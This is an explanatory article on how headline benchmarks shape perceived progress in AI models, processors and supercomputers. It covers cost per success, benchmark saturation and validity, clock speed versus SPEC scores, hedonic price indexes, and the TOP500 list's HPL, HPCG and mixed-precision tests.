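# How the choice of benchmark shapes perceived progress in AI and computing hardware

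## What a headline measure shows and what it leaves out

Computers and AI systems have many properties that matter to their users, but the public, buyers or forecasters usually judge progress in a technology by a single number, called a headline metric. For processors, this was long the clock speed. For supercomputers it is operations per second on a standard problem, for quantum computers the number of qubits (their basic units of information), and for language models the percentage of test questions they answer correctly. Many headline metrics come from a benchmark, which is a fixed task or set of tasks, with scoring rules, for comparing systems. Others, such as clock speed, are specifications that manufacturers publish.

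Apparent progress depends on which measure is reported. A system's score can stay the same while the system becomes far cheaper, or jump because the maker spent much more on each answer.

### Why one number wins

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, trace benchmarks to computer buyers who faced a growing range of machines, particularly public agencies, which had to treat every vendor alike. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, applied the idea to speech recognition. Speech researchers had been used to infrequent evaluations, but a quick, repeatable test let them make a change, check the score and try again.

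Benchmark results soon affected funding too. In a 1987 DARPA test, AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, and *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) lists that result among the causes of a long funding slump. The slump ended in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs.

Once a test exists, a single score is easy to produce, allows products from rival makers to be compared, and fits in a headline. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The longer a test has been in use, the more earlier systems a new one can be compared with.

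Headline results in AI are less comparable than they look because developers often report different benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

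The same study found that people in industry made up 43.9% of benchmark authors and academics 39.0%. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the gap was wider, at 49.3% to 33.0%. Developers also disagree about what a given benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Some classed it as a reasoning benchmark, and xAI at one point listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence". Baack and colleagues left out the technical documents that accompany many models, so their figures describe what developers advertise, which is probably not everything they measure.

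### Four things that go missing

The most obvious omission from a success rate is the cost of running the system. A developer can often raise the rate by paying for the system to work longer on each question.

Energy efficiency is related to cost but separate from it, because prices also reflect margins, subsidies and the age of the equipment. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue from interviews and a computational history of the field that AI's turn to benchmarks led it to focus narrowly on ever-larger models, which held back environmental efficiency, among other things.

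Reliability means that a system behaves the same way under slightly different conditions. In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) name runtime, accuracy and efficiency as the primary outcomes of benchmarking and place reliability and reproducibility among the secondary ones. They also point out that operators often run supercomputer tests with the whole machine reserved, which yields the best achievable speed but is a poor guide to how a shared machine performs on an ordinary day. Average scores can also hide differences in reliability. A system that scores 80% may get every task right four times in five, or it may always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest.

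Finally, a headline measure leaves out how a system reached its result. A model that remembers an answer from its training data gets the same score as one that works it out. A model that needed one try also gets the same score as one whose maker reported the best of fifty, unless the scoring rules forbid reporting only the best try.

### A worked example: cost per success

Suppose system A completes a task 90% of the time at $10 a try, and system B does so 80% of the time at $1 a try. Both are on the cost-performance frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and score, so a buyer cannot use the frontier alone to choose between them.

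What decides it is the cost of a failure. Call that cost F: the time someone needs to spot the error and undo it, say, or a refund to a customer. Let c be the price of a try and p the success rate. If the user retries until the job is done, and the tries are independent, each success takes 1/p tries on average, of which (1 − p)/p fail. So:

cost per success = c/p + F(1 − p)/p = (c + (1 − p)F)/p

| Cost of a failure (F) | System A | System B | Cheaper |
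|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $11.11 | $1.25 | B |
| $50 | $16.67 | $13.75 | B |
| $71 | $19.00 | $19.00 | equal |
| $200 | $33.33 | $51.25 | A |

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes the measure in the top row, which divides the price of an attempt by the success rate. This measure ignores the damage that failures cause. If that damage is included, the two systems swap ranks when it reaches $71, so no single ranking holds for every user.

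The formula assumes that somebody notices each failure and that each retry has a fresh chance of success. If B scores 80% because it never solves a fifth of the tasks, the cost per success on those tasks is infinite and retrying them wastes money.

Many users accept the first answer, right or wrong. Their expected cost is c + (1 − p)F, and the failure cost at which A and B break even rises to $90. Someone whose failures cost $80 would therefore do better with A if retries are possible and B if they are not. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, extend this one-answer formula by adding a price for delay. They guess that an error in a hospital's medical notes costs more than $100. An error in a web shop's search results costs perhaps $1, but every extra tenth of a second there drives customers away. They advise that businesses automating meaningful work should typically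 use the most powerful model, because mistakes cost much more than computing.

That advice is sound for hospitals, but less so where errors cost little. *Artificial Effort* (2026) calculated the cost of using language models in place of paid participants in online experiments. The best models were 82.5% accurate at just under $0.25 a task, and a small one was 78% accurate at $0.03. By the one-answer formula, a mistake has to cost nearly $5 before the more expensive model is worth its price.

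### Goodhart's law and saturation

Headline metrics also change the behaviour of the people whose work they measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once governments used them to set policy. In computing, vendors may tune hardware to a well-known test and neglect new kinds of work. AI developers may train for the style of a test or, worse, on the questions themselves. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a field that keeps only the methods that raise a score will end up with methods suited to that particular test.

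A popular benchmark may become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with nearly equal scores on the headline tests. Lambert recalls in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that these scores didn't help people decide which model to use. People learned how the models differed by working with them.

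Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how often benchmarks fail to distinguish the top models. For each of 60 language-model benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, the amount by which chance alone might move it. They called the result R and defined a saturation index, exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

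The count of saturated benchmarks depends on how the index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. Take a test of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%. Treated as 100 questions, it gets an index of about 0.8 and counts as highly saturated. Treated as 10,000, it gets an index of practically zero. When they removed the adjustment, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. Their finding that hidden test questions give no protection is also weakly supported, since only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. The evidence is stronger that benchmarks with few questions, and older ones, tended to be more saturated.

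Saturation can be good news. If the test was a fair one, the task is done. Whether it was fair is a separate matter.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait like extraversion directly and have to infer it from a questionnaire. "Reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either, so researchers infer it from benchmark scores.

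*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmark creators ensure that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Keyword searches and a language model helped narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445, which 29 experts read and coded. Most of these papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the test was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most papers a reader can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

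These percentages are somewhat noisy, because when two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out tests that companies publish outside conferences, which make up a growing share of the tests developers advertise.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, as an example. They judge it a generally valid test of mathematics at that level. But models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some were trained on the old ones. Concluding that a model reasons logically because it solves these problems also requires an argument that the benchmark's creators did not give.

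Errors in a benchmark can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked the questions, answer keys and model responses on six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were the result of faulty keys, faulty grading or unclear questions. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists dropped some questions they could not repair, so the two scores cover slightly different sets of questions, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 31-point gain.

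### Hardt's defence of rankings

Hardt accepts nearly all of the criticism, including that benchmarks invite gaming and that their scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. Yet the field advanced by competing on them, and Hardt thinks this worked because rankings carry over from one test to another even when scores do not. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, mostly also did well on ImageNet, and in the same order. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same order again.

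In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test in the same way as the original. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost the same. Koyejo concludes in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can measure absolute performance poorly and still point researchers towards better methods, without certifying that any system is fit for use. Practitioners already seem to treat scores this way. In 19 interviews, Hardy and colleagues found that a low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment.

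The evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from image recognition, and Hardt says it weakens for language models. These models each train on a different large part of the internet, so a worse model may score higher just because its training prepared it better for the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, which means that, ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. When the researchers first gave every model the same extra training for each test, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs.

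This restores support for Hardt's claim, but with two limitations. The models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method also ranks models by how well they could perform after preparation, while a customer who uses a model as sold wants to know how well it performs today.

### What a forecaster needs beyond a ranking

Even a perfect ranking shows a forecaster only that this year's model beats last year's, not by how much or whether progress is speeding up. Measuring that requires a series that keeps the same task and rules, and whose units keep their meaning over time. Seconds to finish an unchanged problem come close to such a unit, unlike percentages of correct answers, where a five-point gain removes a tenth of the errors if it starts from 50% and half of them if it starts from 90%.

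AI benchmarks rarely last long enough to form such a series. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025 were no more than about three years old. Tests also change under the same name, as their maintainers replace questions or revise the rules. Joining the old physics scores to the corrected ones would show a 31-point gain for a model that had not changed. The main argument for Linpack, the equation-solving test behind the TOP500 list of supercomputers, is its continuity. Combined indexes are meant to restore continuity for AI by placing many short-lived tests on one scale.

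## Clock speed, nanometre labels and the price of processors

Clock speed, measured in ticks per second, sets the pace at which a processor carries out instructions. It looks ideal for forecasting because the unit has never changed. Intel's 8088, introduced in 1979, ran at 5 MHz (5 million ticks a second). By late 2004 the company's fastest chip ran at 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion), an increase of more than 750 times, according to Gruener in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

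Personal computers used to compete on "megahertz and price", as Intel's Otellini (2001) recalled in a speech to developers, *Keynote Transcript*. In the 1990s, Intel learned that many buyers used megahertz to compare performance even between different types of processor, so it introduced iCOMP, a weighted index of benchmarks, as a better measure. Its rivals AMD and Cyrix labelled some of their chips with the clock speed of the Intel Pentium whose performance they claimed to match.

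For most of that decade, though, megahertz was a fair guide to progress over time, and if anything understated it. Intel's Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, wrote that clock rates had risen 50-fold over the previous ten years and performance 75-fold. Megahertz was a poor guide for buyers comparing chips of different designs.

### Cycles per instruction

A clock rate gives the number of ticks, or cycles, in a second but not how much work the chip does in each. The time a program takes depends on both:

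run time = instructions × cycles per instruction / clock rate

Suppose a program executes a billion instructions. A 2.0 GHz chip that averages 1.6 cycles per instruction takes 0.80 seconds. A 1.5 GHz chip that averages 1.0 cycle per instruction takes 0.67 seconds, so it finishes first although its clock is 25% slower. Different processor families may also need different numbers of instructions for the same job. Clock rates are therefore a safe comparison only between chips of the same design.

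Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 with a design that favoured high clock speed. Processors handle instructions on an assembly line called a pipeline, and engineers can shorten each clock tick by dividing the pipeline into more, smaller stages. When a program reaches a fork, the processor predicts which branch it will take and starts on the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, the processor has to discard those instructions and refill the pipeline, which takes more ticks when there are more stages.

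*The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, by Hinton, Sager and colleagues at Intel, describes a 20-stage pipeline for recovering from a mispredicted branch, compared with 10 stages in the Pentium III. The engineers estimated that a 50% higher clock rate might bring only 30% more performance, which by the formula means about 15% more cycles per instruction. They considered this worthwhile because the chip was still faster overall, but a buyer who judged it by clock rate would overestimate its performance. Three months before the launch, Microprocessor Report's *Pentium 4 (Partially) Previewed* (2000) pointed out that deep pipelines typically complete fewer instructions per clock cycle, especially in office software, and that Intel had released no performance data.

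AMD released the Athlon XP in 2001. Tom's Hardware found in *Performance Matters* that a 1,533 MHz version matched or beat a Pentium 4 clocked almost 33% faster, which implies the Athlon needed about a quarter fewer cycles for the same work. AMD sold it as the "1800+" and moved the clock speed to the small print to counter what it called the "megahertz myth", eWeek reported in *AMD Rolls Out Athlon XP*. AMD based the model numbers on 14 benchmarks. Tom's Hardware thought this chip deserved 1900+ or even 2000+, but AMD had set the scale with Intel's next, more efficient Pentium 4 in mind.

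### Why clock rates stalled

Intel expected clock speeds to keep rising, and its past forecasts gave it reason to. In 1989 its engineers forecast that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, and the Pentium 4 launched at six times that speed. The company's next forecasts were too high.

| Intel's forecast | Forecast clock rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In 1989, for 2000 | over 250 MHz | 1.5 GHz |
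| In about 2001, for 2005 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| In February 2001, for 2010 | 20–30 GHz | about 3 GHz |
| In August 2001, for the Pentium 4's lifetime | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| In 2002, for 2010 | 15 GHz | about 3 GHz |

Gelsinger made both forecasts for 2010, the second in a speech reported by IT World Canada. Otellini made the forecast for the Pentium 4's lifetime, and the 2005 forecast appears in AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) gives the outcome for 2010, which is the average clock speed of desktop chips that Intel introduced from 2010 to 2013. The fastest chips ran somewhat above that average but far below 15 GHz.

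Heat was the obstacle to raising clock rates. The power a switching transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock rate. If engineers shrink all the transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their former size, its capacitance also falls to 0.7. If they also cut the voltage to 0.7 and run the clock 1/0.7 (about 1.4) times as fast, the power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² / 0.7 = 0.49. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its former area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before. This relationship, called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM, let manufacturers raise clock rates for decades without overheating their chips.

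Dennard scaling broke down in the early 2000s, when engineers could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking too much current while switched off. At a constant voltage, a transistor shrunk to half the area and run at a correspondingly faster clock speed uses as much power as before, so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation.

In the same paper that forecasts 20–30 GHz, Gelsinger also projects that processors would soon need prohibitive amounts of power if existing trends continued. He recommends putting several processors on one chip, but does not explain how a 20 GHz chip would stay cool.

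In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 and turned to dual-core chips, which have two processors (cores) on one piece of silicon (Singer, 2004, *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*). The company gave no specific reason, but an analyst cited in Semiconductor Digest (2004) suggested that power and heat were the cause.

Transistors still kept shrinking. According to Byrne and colleagues, Intel took an average of 1.9 years to cut the width of its smallest features by 30%, both in the decade before 2004 and in the decade after.

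Manufacturers name each of these steps after a length, originally that of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. An Intel table in AnandTech's *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes* gives 0.50 microns for both the process and the gate in 1993, and 0.35 microns for both in 1995. By 1999 the "0.18-micron" process had 0.13-micron gates, and Intel reported transistors of 0.06 microns (60 nanometres) from the "0.13-micron" process that followed. Today a name like "3 nm" marks a generation and doesn't match any dimension of the transistor. Nobody can use the name to work out how many transistors fit on a chip or to compare two manufacturers.

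### Timing real programs

The industry corrected for clock speed mainly by timing processors on real programs. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation, sets the tests and publishes results that its members submit. Its processor suite has included a compiler, a chess program, file compression and simulations of the weather and of car crashes. SPEC converts each program's running time into a score, where higher is better, and combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a 10% gain counts the same on any program. The "speed" score is based on running one task at a time, while the "rate" score is based on running several copies at once and so reflects extra cores more fully.

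SPEC scores show that processor performance kept rising after 2004, though more slowly than before, while clock rates hardly moved. Byrne and colleagues, who extended earlier work by Unni Pillai, found that performance rose 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013 on the rate score. Even 29% a year compounds to a tenfold gain over those nine years, when someone who followed only clock speed would have concluded that progress had stopped.

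The rate score overstates progress for a user whose software runs on a single core. According to figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, cited in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, single-threaded performance (the speed of one sequence of instructions) grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also objects that SPEC's suite ignores the economic importance of its tasks. In the 2000 version, a simulation of quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks, had the same weight as image recognition, though Nordhaus notes that families probably don't run such simulations at home. SPEC also revises the suite every few years, so anyone who wants a long series has to combine results from different versions.

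Byrne and colleagues found scores for 177 of Intel's desktop models from 2000 to 2013, about half of the total. In the first five years, the models with scores were mostly the expensive ones, with an average launch price of $511, compared with $198 for those without. Manufacturers also advertised their scores, as Intel (2004) did when it promoted a 3.40 GHz Pentium 4 as the fastest Windows desktop processor on SPEC's tests.

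Two benchmarks can rank computers in much the same order and still give different rates of progress. Nordhaus compared two other suites, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 computers. The logarithms of the scores had a correlation of 0.96, but performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on one suite and 27% on the other. The comparison covers only eleven months, so both rates are very uncertain. In a comparison of seven machines over two years, SPEC and WorldBench gave almost identical rates.

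### The cost of a computation

Neither a clock rate nor a SPEC score includes the price, so economists track the price of a unit of performance.

Nordhaus estimated the cost of computation for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. At that rate, a million computations take 278 hours. In 2006 prices, a million computations cost around $500 by hand and six billionths of a cent on the best computers of 2006, a fall by a factor of about seven trillion.

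Almost all of the fall in the cost of computing came after the mid-1940s; before then, the cost barely changed. It fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980, although the decline slowed towards the end of that period for reasons Nordhaus could not explain, and by about 47% a year after 1980. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37% and 64%.) Between 1938 and 2006, computing power grew about 10% a year faster than clock rates, which compounds to a gap of nearly a thousandfold.

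Such a long series has to join several measures: addition speed for the early machines, formulas that combine arithmetic speed and memory for the middle period, and benchmarks such as SPEC for recent ones. Errors could build up at each join. Nordhaus checked for this by having a 1.7 GHz Dell do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this test and 410 billion times by the series. The figures are close, but the test covers only arithmetic. Modern computers do many things that earlier ones could not do at any price, so the series probably understates the improvement.

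The US government's price index for personal computers fell more slowly, by about 25% a year from 1990 to 2004, against 44% a year in Nordhaus's series from 1990 to 2002. One reason is that prices of the parts other than the processor probably fell more slowly. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Pentium 4. But in Nordhaus's illustration, leaving out the other parts adds only three percentage points to the annual decline. The government indexes also contained no direct measure of performance.

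### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

Byrne and colleagues examined how official statisticians measure processor prices. The US Producer Price Index uses the matched-model method, which follows each product's price from one period to the next and averages the changes, so it never compares a new chip with an old one.

Suppose a chip with a SPEC score of 100 costs $300, and a year later its maker releases one that scores 150 at the same price. The price per SPEC point has fallen by a third, from $3 to $2. A matched-model index records a fall of a third if the maker cuts the old chip to $200 so that it still sells, but no change if the old chip stays at $300.

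Intel became less likely to cut a desktop chip's list price soon after introducing it. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within four quarters. The share dropped to about 60% for the chips of 2004–2009 and about 20% for those of 2010–2012. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or was giving large customers discounts that the lists don't show.

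A hedonic index avoids the problem by using the whole range of chips on sale to estimate the price of a given quality. Byrne and colleagues took two neighbouring years at a time and fitted this equation:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × D

D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b reflects how much more a faster chip costs, and d is the change in log price for the same performance. For 2012–2013, d was −0.251. Since e^−0.251 is 0.78, the same performance cost 22% less in the second year. The preferred version uses only list prices from a chip's first four quarters, because later list prices may not reflect what buyers paid, or may belong to chips that few people still bought.

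| Average annual change in processor prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all list prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical specifications, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Over the four years to 2013, the price of processor performance that initially cost $100 fell to $78 according to the official index and to $11 according to the preferred hedonic index.

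The bottom row shows how much a hedonic index depends on its measure of quality. For that version, Byrne and colleagues replaced the SPEC score with seven specifications, including clock speed, the number of cores and the amount of built-in memory. The index matched the others until 2004. Then its estimate of quality flattened along with clock speed, so it missed much of the later fall in prices.

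The evidence that the official index understated the fall in processor prices is hard to dispute. Among chips with SPEC scores, the average launch price fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, before adjusting for better performance, and did not fall more slowly towards the end. The size of the error is less certain. Including all list prices reduces the estimated price decline for 2009–2013 from 42% a year to 27%. Nearly half of the preferred index's fall over those four years, measured in logarithms, also came in 2010–2011, when the price of a given level of performance dropped by 64%.

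The same bias can arise wherever improvements come from new products while old ones keep their prices, as Zhu (2026) found for AI services in *The Price of Intelligence*. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) looked at computing as a whole, including cloud computing and new types of chip, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

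## The TOP500 list of supercomputers

Every June and November since 1993, the TOP500 project has published a ranked list of supercomputers, which are machines with thousands of processors working together. It ranks them by how many floating-point operations (FLOPs, arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point) they complete per second on a test called High Performance Linpack (HPL). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an exaflop is 10¹⁸.

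An HPL score measures finished work, unlike a clock rate. It also differs from peak performance, the theoretical speed of a machine whose arithmetic units are all busy on every clock cycle. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, has the highest peak on the list, at 2.821 exaflops, compared with 2.736 for LineShine in Shenzhen. But LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflops on HPL and El Capitan 1.809, so LineShine ranked first in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

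### What HPL computes

HPL solves n equations in n unknowns. The coefficients form an n-by-n table of random numbers with practically no zeros, which mathematicians call a dense matrix. The program subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown, then does the same with the second, and so on. Removing the first unknown takes about 2n² operations, one multiplication and one subtraction for each number in the table. The table that remains shrinks at each step, and the total comes to about 2n³/3. Making the same changes to the right-hand sides of the equations takes about n² operations, and finding the unknowns from the last one back to the first takes about n² more. So:

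HPL score = (2n³/3 + 2n²) / run time in seconds

Operators choose n, the number of equations, and usually make it large enough to fill the machine's memory. The list's data file, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), gives an n of 37.6 million for LineShine. At 8 bytes a number, the n-by-n table of coefficients occupies 11.3 petabytes. Solving the system takes 3.6 × 10²² operations, or about four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflops.

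The number of operations grows with the cube of n, but the amount of data grows only with its square, so each number in LineShine's table is used in about 25 million operations on average. Processors can copy a block of the table into the small, fast memory on the chip and do a lot of arithmetic on it before loading the next. A machine with fast arithmetic therefore scores well even if its main memory is slow.

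The Linpack test also requires less data movement per operation than it used to, although its rules have hardly changed. In *Supercomputer Benchmarks*, Strohmaier (2016), one of the list's organisers, puts the minimum at 12/n bytes per operation, where n is the number of unknowns. Linpack users solved for 100 unknowns in 1979 and about 10 million in 2016, which cut that minimum by a factor of 100,000.

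### HPCG and the speed of memory

High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG) also solves a large set of equations, but nearly all of their coefficients are zero. Such sparse equations arise when scientists simulate heat or airflow on a grid, because each point depends directly only on its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes through the whole matrix of coefficients. In each pass, the processor uses a coefficient in only a few operations before it needs the next one. Strohmaier estimates that HPCG moves at least 4 bytes for every operation, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

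LineShine also leads on HPCG, but its 22.00 petaflops is only 1.0% of its HPL score. El Capitan is second with 17.41 petaflops, also about 1.0% of its HPL score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020 whose processors have unusually fast memory, ranks ninth on HPL with 442 petaflops. It ranks third on HPCG with 16.00 petaflops, 3.6% of its HPL score. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 37% faster on HPCG.

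The two tests also give different histories of the past decade.

| | Leader in November 2016 | Fugaku (2020) | LineShine (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL, petaflops | 93.0 | 442 | 2,198 |
| HPCG, petaflops | 0.603 | 16.0 | 22.0 |

The best HPL score rose about fivefold in the period up to 2020 and about fivefold again since then. The best HPCG score rose 27-fold up to 2020, but by little more than a third since. HPCG scores grew more than HPL scores over the whole decade, so HPL understated progress on sparse problems. Since 2020, however, HPL has greatly overstated that progress.

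Most scientific programs probably fall between the extremes of HPL and HPCG. In 2016, according to Strohmaier's slides, machines typically reached 67% of their peak on HPL, 1.8% on HPCG, and 5.6% on HPGMG, another test built around sparse equations. A centre can't predict from any of these results how fast its own programs will run.

### Energy and lower precision

The Green500 ranks the same machines by HPL operations per second per watt. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes a version of HPL that uses different arithmetic. Ordinary HPL uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. In HPL-MxP, a machine does the long elimination with shorter numbers, such as 16-bit ones, and gets a rough answer. It then calculates the remaining error more precisely and corrects the answer, repeating this until the result is as accurate as a 64-bit one. Each correction takes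 on the order of n² operations, so the corrections add little to the run time.

| System | HPL, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPL-MxP, petaflops | HPL gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 (1st) | 22.00 (1st) | 7,920 (4th) | 52.1 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 (2nd) | 17.41 (2nd) | 16,700 (1st) | 60.9 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 (3rd) | 14.05 (4th) | 11,400 (3rd) | 55.0 |
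| Aurora (US) | 1,012 (4th) | 5.61 (6th) | 11,600 (2nd) | 26.2 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1,000 (5th) | no result | 7,920 (5th) | 63.3 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 (9th) | 16.00 (3rd) | 2,000 (10th) | 14.8 |
| KAIROS (France) | 3 (about 445th) | outside top ten | outside top ten | 73.3 (1st) |

These figures come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which covers the June edition. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reported that the HPL top ten and the top three on HPCG and HPL-MxP were the same in November.

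El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine in mixed precision. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the gap to LineShine's use of only general-purpose processors, with no accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. AI models train mostly in low precision, so LineShine's first place on HPL is not evidence of a Chinese lead in AI computing. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from recent Nvidia AI chips, ranks 21st on HPL but seventh on HPL-MxP, where it runs 24 times as fast as it does on HPL.

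The same announcement attributes the order of the top three machines on the Green500 to size, since all three share a design and smaller installations tend to be more efficient. KAIROS, the smallest, does rank first. But second-placed ROMEO-2025 is more efficient than the third machine despite being about 1.5 times as fast, so something besides size must matter, perhaps tuning or cooling.

Green500 scores are based on HPL, so they share its bias towards arithmetic. By that measure, LineShine is 3.5 times as efficient as Fugaku. Dividing their HPCG scores by the same power figures gives about the same efficiency for both machines, just over half a gigaflop per watt. This comparison is rough because operators measured the power during HPL runs, and a machine may draw less while it waits for memory.

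Mixed precision has complicated the benchmarks' rules. *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports that Japan's ABCI 3.0 ran HPL-MxP in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and took sixth and tenth place on the same list, because nobody had specified how to treat several levels of precision. On HPL itself, the organisers forbid the Ozaki scheme, a way of getting 64-bit accuracy from low-precision units, which Lockwood notes can reach the same answer much faster than 64-bit hardware. The ban keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but HPL can therefore understate how quickly a machine with AI chips could solve a scientist's equations.

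### The case against the list

Strohmaier's slides include the critics' main complaints, which are that HPL no longer resembles most of the work supercomputers do and that it is too easy to build "stunt machines" that score well but have little other use. Critics could point to China's Sunway TaihuLight, which led the list in November 2016 with an HPL score almost nine times that of Japan's K computer. The K computer came first on HPCG, scoring 62% higher than TaihuLight.

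A machine with a low HPCG score can still do useful scientific work. Teams using TaihuLight won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards outstanding performance on scientific applications, in 2016 and 2017. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), LineShine already runs 22 applications across the whole machine, and one of them reached the final of the 2026 prize.

The stronger complaint is about purchasing. A centre must divide a fixed budget between arithmetic, memory, networks and storage, and spending on arithmetic raises its rank the most. Tohoku University's NEC SX-ACE shows what a centre that buys for rank might miss. It had very fast memory for its size but reached only 123 teraflops on HPL, well short of the 349 needed for last place on the November 2016 list. Yet it sustained 10.7% of its peak on HPCG. To match the SX-ACE on HPCG, a machine with typical efficiencies for that year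 would have needed about 520 teraflops on HPL, more than four times the SX-ACE's score.

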